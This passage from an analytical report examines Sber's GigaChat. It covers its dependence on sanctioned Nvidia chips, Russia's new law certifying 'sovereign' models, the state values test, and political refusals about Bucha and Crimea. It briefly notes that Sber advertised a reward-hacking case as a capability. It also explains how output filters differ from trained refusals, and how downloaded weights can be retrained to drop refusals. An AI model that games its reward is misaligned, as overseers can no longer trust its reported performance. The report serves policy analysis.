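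Sber's entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on the benchmark site MERA lists 32 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes Sber's hardware as a mixture of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products that are not yet competitive. A stockpile from before the war can't include H100s, because Nvidia began shipping them only in late 2022, so Sber either got them through intermediaries or rents them.

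In October 2024 Bloomberg traced more than a thousand high-end Dell servers to one such intermediary, an Indian pharmaceutical company that had exported them to Russia within a few months. Each server can hold eight H100s. No public evidence connects the servers with Sber, but they show that restricted chips reach Russia in the thousands. Buyers still have to pay middlemen and can't count on the next delivery.

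Sber's instructions for GigaChat 4 are also based on chips that Nvidia is barred from selling in Russia. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 708 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the recommended set-up is two servers with sixteen chips in total, according to Antipov. Faisal reports that the more precise 16-bit version needs four servers. For a Russian company, the easiest alternative to running the flagship on its own premises in this way is to rent it from Sber.

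### Why Chinese chips are hard to get

The most likely chip for Gref's plan is Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR version in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that its manufacturer, SMIC, has to discard many faulty chips and needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered $5.6 billion worth early in the year, more than Sber's entire 2026 AI budget of about $4 billion. Alibaba and Tencent are also buying. Huawei has little commercial reason to put a sanctioned foreign bank ahead of its largest domestic customers, so Sber's best hope is that Beijing intervenes. The declaration that Putin and Xi Jinping signed in May calls for closer cooperation on AI but doesn't commit anyone to deliver chips.

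The 950PR is a good chip for running models. Tom's Hardware places it between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei claims it has 2.8 times the performance of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, but that comparison depends on a 4-bit number format that the H20 doesn't natively support. The 950PR specializes in processing the user's input before the model starts to answer, which would suit a model that accepts a million tokens.

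Huawei did not plan to ship its training chip, the 950DT, until the last quarter of 2026. Its memory holds 144 gigabytes and transfers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's H200, which launched in 2023. Sber would also have to adapt training software that it developed on Nvidia hardware. Chinese chips could therefore help Sber serve its customers fairly soon, and free its Nvidia chips for training, but they are unlikely to produce a leap in 2027 by themselves.

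Russian chips are much further off. In January 2026 Sber paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, mostly for defence and industry. By 2030 Russia aims to make chips with 65-nanometre technology, roughly 25 years behind the leading edge. If "the whole technology stack" includes accelerators, Gref cannot keep his promise in 2027.

### What chips do not explain

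Chinese labs also work under American chip controls, though looser ones, and they are ahead of Sber. Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at 284 billion parameters, well under half as many as GigaChat 4 has. DeepSeek's successor to that model, V4.1 Flash, beats GigaChat 4 by a wide margin on DeepSWE and Humanity's Last Exam. If V4.1 Flash is about the same size as V4 Flash, GigaChat 4's lower scores on those tests are not due to Sber being unable to build a large enough model.

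Chips may still account for part of the difference. Besides the final training run, a lab uses them to test hundreds of ideas that fail, generate synthetic text and run reinforcement learning on a huge number of tasks. A lab with ten times as many chips learns faster which methods work. *GigaChat Family*, by Sber's developers, gives the computing power required as the main reason so few foundation models exist for Russian.

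Vedyakhin's claim that talent makes up for hardware has the same difficulty. There is some evidence for it, since Sber made GigaChat 3.5 nearly half the size of its predecessor, which IT Brief UK notes lowers the hardware requirements for anyone who runs it. But the main techniques behind those savings are public, and many came from China, so a competitor with 100,000 chips can also use them to do more with its hardware, as Sber does with 2,000.

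Russia's AI talent is hard to measure. Some AI developers left the country, especially during the mobilisation of 2022. Vedyakhin said in 2024 that people were coming back but gave no numbers. Sber still has engineers who can train a model of 708 billion parameters. It is more doubtful that Sber has enough of them to invent methods that others copy.

Electricity looks like a weaker explanation than Gref made it in 2024, because for now Sber is limited more by chips and money. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so even one of Sber's old 40-megawatt data centres could power more than 25,000, over ten times what GigaChat 4 seems to have needed. A 200-megawatt site could power about 130,000. Power would limit Sber if it could buy that many chips, but at $30,000 each they would cost about $4 billion before any middleman's margin, which is Sber's whole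 AI budget for the year.

A shortage of Russian text probably explains little of the lag, because Sber trains on text in many languages and GigaChat does best in Russian. Weak competition may explain more, since American labs do not offer their models in Russia. Vedyakhin's reasons for choosing GigaChat had more to do with language and local servers than with the model's ability, and Sber can keep such customers with a model a year behind the best. It still has some pressure to improve, because any Russian company with the hardware can download a strong Chinese model for free.

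Falling prices help explain why the lag, measured in months, has not grown much. If a given level of ability becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, a follower can reach last year's frontier for a small fraction of what the leaders paid. That makes it affordable to stay a year behind, but catching up means paying what the leaders pay. However, Gref's figure seems to describe the price of using models, and training costs may not fall as fast.

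### Foreign users of the open weights

Sanctions also limit who abroad can use GigaChat 4, despite its MIT licence. Sber issued the licence, and American law forbids almost any dealing with the bank. Faisal advises people in the United States to check the sanctions rules before downloading the weights. US sanctions law exempts published information, but it is unclear whether that covers model weights. An American who paid Sber for access to GigaChat through its cloud would much more clearly violate the sanctions.

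Companies in countries that have not imposed their own sanctions, such as India or Brazil, can run the weights without paying Sber. Their risk is small, although Washington can penalise foreigners for significant transactions with a blocked bank. Sber distributes the weights through Hugging Face, an American company that could remove them at any time, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

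## In what sense is GigaChat a sovereign model aligned with the state?

GigaChat is sovereign in that a Russian company trained it, holds the weights and can run it without anyone's permission, but its chips and many of its techniques are foreign. The assistant tends to avoid answering questions on sensitive political subjects, which spares the state embarrassment but is less than some Russian officials want. The state has not yet certified any model as sovereign, because the legal provisions for certification take effect only on 1 March 2027.

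### Putin's case

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin said that Russia was relying on sovereign foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. His reason, as quoted by ПРАЙМ, was that they add to the country's technological, industrial and scientific potential. He also said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, according to РИА Новости.

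In remarks covered by Vedomosti, he argued that Russia must not let others gain the power to cut it off from AI at the press of a button. He also warned that AI with foreign values could shape people's minds.

At a conference hosted by Sber, Putin proposed a smartphone screen that would let users choose an AI app, and public-private partnerships to build data centres faster. He also wants to extend the national AI strategy from 2030 to as late as 2036, according to Шилова's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026). Sber stands to gain from all of these plans.

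Putin has also revised his well-known remark that whoever held a monopoly in AI would be "ruler of the world". He now says that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together, according to РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). This may well be right, but it also suits Russia, whose best model is about a year behind.

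The concern about values goes back several years. At the conference in November 2023, Putin called a foreign monopoly over AI in Russia unacceptable and promised money for supercomputers and education, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin* quotes him in November 2025 as saying that language models can influence people's worldviews and shape the "semantic space" of whole countries. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he wanted a national group to coordinate work on Russian models.

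There is evidence that models carry the outlook of the places they come from. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted outright refusals separately from answers that left out important facts, and found both in models from every region, mostly in ways that fitted the developer's home audience. This supports Putin's worry about foreign models, but it also gives users in other countries reason to worry about Russian ones.

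### What the law calls sovereign

The government's first draft of an AI law, from spring 2026, was much stricter than the one Putin signed in July. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes the draft's category of "trusted" models, whose security federal agencies would have had to verify. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) explains that the authorities meant to use these models in government and critical infrastructure. The revised bill dropped the category.

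The draft would also have required sovereign and national models to be trained only on data of Russian origin and developed only by Russian citizens. The oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti and several others objected that such rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to release products, according to Antipov's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026). GigaChat would almost certainly have failed the data rule, since most of the web text used to train its first open model was in English.

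The adopted law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two categories, sovereign and national. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the conditions:

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A Russian company in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than 50% of the votes | The same |
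| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | The same |
| Content | Confirmed as complying with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Development | The Russian developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The Russian developer determines the essential characteristics and may use open-source components |

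A national model can therefore start from a foreign one. ПРАЙМ reports that draft by-laws the digital ministry published on 27 November 2026 would also require the national model's developer to be able to retrain it freely, even if that changes what the model does.

In June, an unnamed source told the newspaper РБК that Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model, according to Meduza. Antipov's sources placed Yandex's model in the national category. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev expects to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027 (Церковный, *Шадаев*, 2026).

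The status brings commercial benefits. Developers get access to state data, apart from personal information and legally protected secrets, and can request data that the state has not yet catalogued. They may also train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. This exemption applies only to sovereign and national models, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта…»* (2026), so other developers have to negotiate with rights holders. It is unclear how a company can rely on the exemption during training, since the state can certify a model only after it exists.

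The government may also decide in which areas only sovereign or national models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. The full list is still to come, and organisations already using other models in those areas can keep them until September 2032.

### Control of the weights and data

GigaChat does well on this test. Sber trained the model itself, has the weights and serves Russian customers from Russian data centres, so no foreign company can turn it off or change how it behaves.

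A Chinese model with open weights gives a Russian company much the same protection against being cut off as a model trained in Russia, once the company has copied it to its own servers. Alibaba could stop publishing new versions of Qwen, but it could not disable the copies already downloaded. Putin's fear of being cut off is therefore a good argument against renting AI from an American company, but a weaker one for training a model from scratch. Training its own models gives Sber the ability to build the next one if foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

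The legal requirement of full reproducibility could be a problem for Sber, which used trillions of tokens of synthetic text in training. If Sber kept that text, it can repeat the training even without the models that generated it. But the published conditions leave unclear whether a Russian developer has carried out "every stage" if a foreign model generated some of the text.

Because Sber published GigaChat 4's weights under the MIT licence, anyone may retrain the model so that its answers reflect any political view, and neither Sber nor the Kremlin can prevent it.

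### Independence in design and hardware

GigaChat is more independent of foreign models than its main Russian competitors. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta found in tests that T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 was based on Qwen3-32B and the telecoms company MTS's Cotype on Qwen-2.5-32B. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, which reports the tests, calls GigaChat the only technically "sovereign" Russian AI, though with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3.

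GigaChat is much less independent in hardware, since Sber trains and runs its models largely on chips that Nvidia is barred from selling to Russia. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* argues that the Kremlin's broader claims of AI sovereignty also depend on grey-market hardware. The law's conditions for a sovereign model, as listed by Pepeliaev Group, include a Russian-owned data centre in Russia but nothing about who made its chips, so a model trained entirely on smuggled H100s could qualify.

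This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to have any sovereign models in 2027. But it leaves out dependence on chips, which Washington has actually used against Sber.

### Answers that fit the state's positions

There is little evidence on how GigaChat handles political questions. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an article by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, gives the most direct account. It reports that in tests GigaChat and YandexGPT consistently evaded questions about the status of Crimea and about war crimes such as Russian troops' killing of hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in 2022. The models offered to change the subject or gave vague, neutral replies.

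The article does not list its questions or report the number of trials or the refusal rate, and its authors are hardly neutral. Still, its description matches GigaChat's stock refusals. In them, Sber says that language models have no opinions of their own and only generalise from publicly available information, and that the company may restrict conversations on sensitive topics to avoid mistakes and misinterpretation.

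A simpler explanation for GigaChat's silence is legal risk. Since March 2022, Russians have faced prison for spreading what the state considers false information about its army, and a large bank like Sber would not want a court to test how that law applies to a chatbot. Declining to answer is the safest policy, because an accurate answer about Bucha could be illegal and the official answer would hurt the model's credibility.

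Some in Moscow are dissatisfied with the models' silence. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center, former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of the presidential human rights council have criticised Russian models as too liberal and insufficiently patriotic. Nationalists complain that the models' answers do not state plainly that the occupied regions belong to Russia. These complaints are some evidence that Russian chatbots do not reliably repeat the official line.

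Sber had faced similar criticism before over its image model. In 2023 Sergei Mironov, the leader of the party A Just Russia – For Truth, asked the prosecutor general to investigate Kandinsky 2.1. He complained that it gave a negative image of Russia and, for example, produced Ukrainian flags when asked for pictures of Donbas or Crimea as part of Russia. Prosecutors seem to have taken no public action, and Sber released Kandinsky 3.0 that November. The flags probably came from the training data. An image model learns which objects tend to appear with which words, and pictures of Donbas from around the world would often have included a Ukrainian flag.

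GigaChat has the same problem with text. A model trained largely on the international web picks up views from it, regardless of who owns the data centre.

#### Filters and weights

A developer can deal with unwanted answers by training the model further or by adding a filter. Further training changes the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to produce those answers. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's question before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and substitutes a stock message if it detects a forbidden subject.

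When researchers at the Policy Genome project asked Yandex's assistant Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first answered correctly that it was not, then replaced the answer with a refusal. The refusal seems to have come from a separate filter, since the model had already produced the correct answer.

Sber also has a filter. Its documentation for programmers lists "blacklist" as one reason an answer may end, which applies when a request falls under its restrictions on certain topics. People who download GigaChat's weights do not get the filter, so the open versions should refuse less often than the assistant, unless Sber also trained the model itself to refuse. Nobody appears to have published a comparison, though it would be fairly easy to put the same few hundred questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English to the assistant and to one of the smaller open models.

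Even if Sber has trained refusals into the weights, users can train them out. The American company Perplexity did this in February 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, publishing a version that answers questions on subjects censored in China. Any political control the state has over GigaChat therefore applies mainly to Sber's own service. That is probably enough for the state, because few Russians will run a model with 708 billion parameters themselves.

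#### The values test

The law would make this informal caution a condition for official status. On 30 November 2026, the television channel TV Rain found the digital ministry's draft rules for confirming that large models comply with Russian law and traditional values. Earlier that month, the presidential administration had said that sovereign models should be checked this way, according to Татар-информ's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

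The values are very broad. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* quotes the list from the earlier draft law, which includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family and historical memory, but also human rights, mercy and justice. Nobody can derive the correct answer to a question about Bucha from this list, so what the test means in practice will depend on which questions the examiners ask and which answers they accept.

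The earlier draft also called for training that reinforced traditional values, but Pepeliaev Group's list of conditions in the adopted law includes only the check. Sber could pass with a better filter if the examiners test the assistant as users see it, but it might have to retrain the model if they test the weights.

The test is officially voluntary. Laboratories will carry it out, and passing it will give access to state support and public procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). A small developer may be free to skip it, but Sber could hardly decline after years of presenting GigaChat as Russia's own model.

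### Users at home and abroad

Russians do not seem to strongly prefer sovereign models. Sber has about 12 million monthly AI users, but Yandex's Alice reaches far more people through smart speakers, a browser and a search engine. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about 43% of the Russian market. Russians can reach ChatGPT only through a VPN or an intermediary.

Putin's choice screen could change this, depending on which apps are on it. After a 2017 settlement with Russia's competition authority, Google had to offer Android users there a similar choice of search engine, and Yandex's share of mobile searches rose. Yandex might well benefit most again, since Alice is better known than GigaChat.

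Sber has a surer route to customers through the state. In 2025 Putin asked the government and the regions for a national plan to introduce generative AI, with the aim of having products based on it in all key industries by 2030. He called the plan the most important tool for creating demand for Russian models, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports. Shadayev wants sovereign and national models to have priority in education, health care, government and critical infrastructure. Schools and hospitals would then choose from a short list of models that would almost certainly include GigaChat.

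A protected market would help Sber recover its costs, but it could weaken the pressure to improve GigaChat. Sber would still face competition there from national models built on Qwen or DeepSeek.

The law also promises developers support with exports, according to Antipov. Kazakhstan's president, who shared the stage with Putin at AI Journey, expressed interest in Russian high technology. But Putin's argument that foreign models shape citizens' minds also works against GigaChat abroad. A government that accepts it will not want a model whose values were approved by examiners in Moscow. Open weights are Sber's best answer, because a buyer can run the model in its own country and retrain it.

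### What Sber publishes about risks

Sber has signed or published several documents on responsible AI. It was among the first signatories of Russia's AI ethics code in 2021, and in 2025 it published a catalogue of about 70 threats to the security of AI systems. In November 2026 it signed a manifesto on people and AI agents, as did Shadayev.

None of this amounts to a frontier safety framework. In one, a developer specifies which dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, and which results would require stronger safeguards or stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, including China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. Sber was not one of them and does not appear to have published an equivalent since.

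The omission matters more now that Sber gives away its flagship model. GigaChat 4 matches Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with special protections against its use in making weapons. GigaChat 4 is much weaker on academic questions, so it may well be less dangerous, and stronger Chinese models are already free to download. But these are guesses rather than test results, and Sber cannot recall the weights if they are wrong. Sber also advertised a case of reward hacking as an ability, which suggests that safety researchers may have had little say in the release.

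The state's own check mainly covers what a model tells its users. A model could answer questions about family and Fatherland exactly as the state wants and still be good at writing malware. The law also contains something closer to a safety rule, which from March 2027 requires developers of sovereign and national models to take measures to keep them secure, set rules for their operation and keep enough technical documentation for someone to assess whether they are safe to use. Pepeliaev Group mentions no duty to publish any of this.
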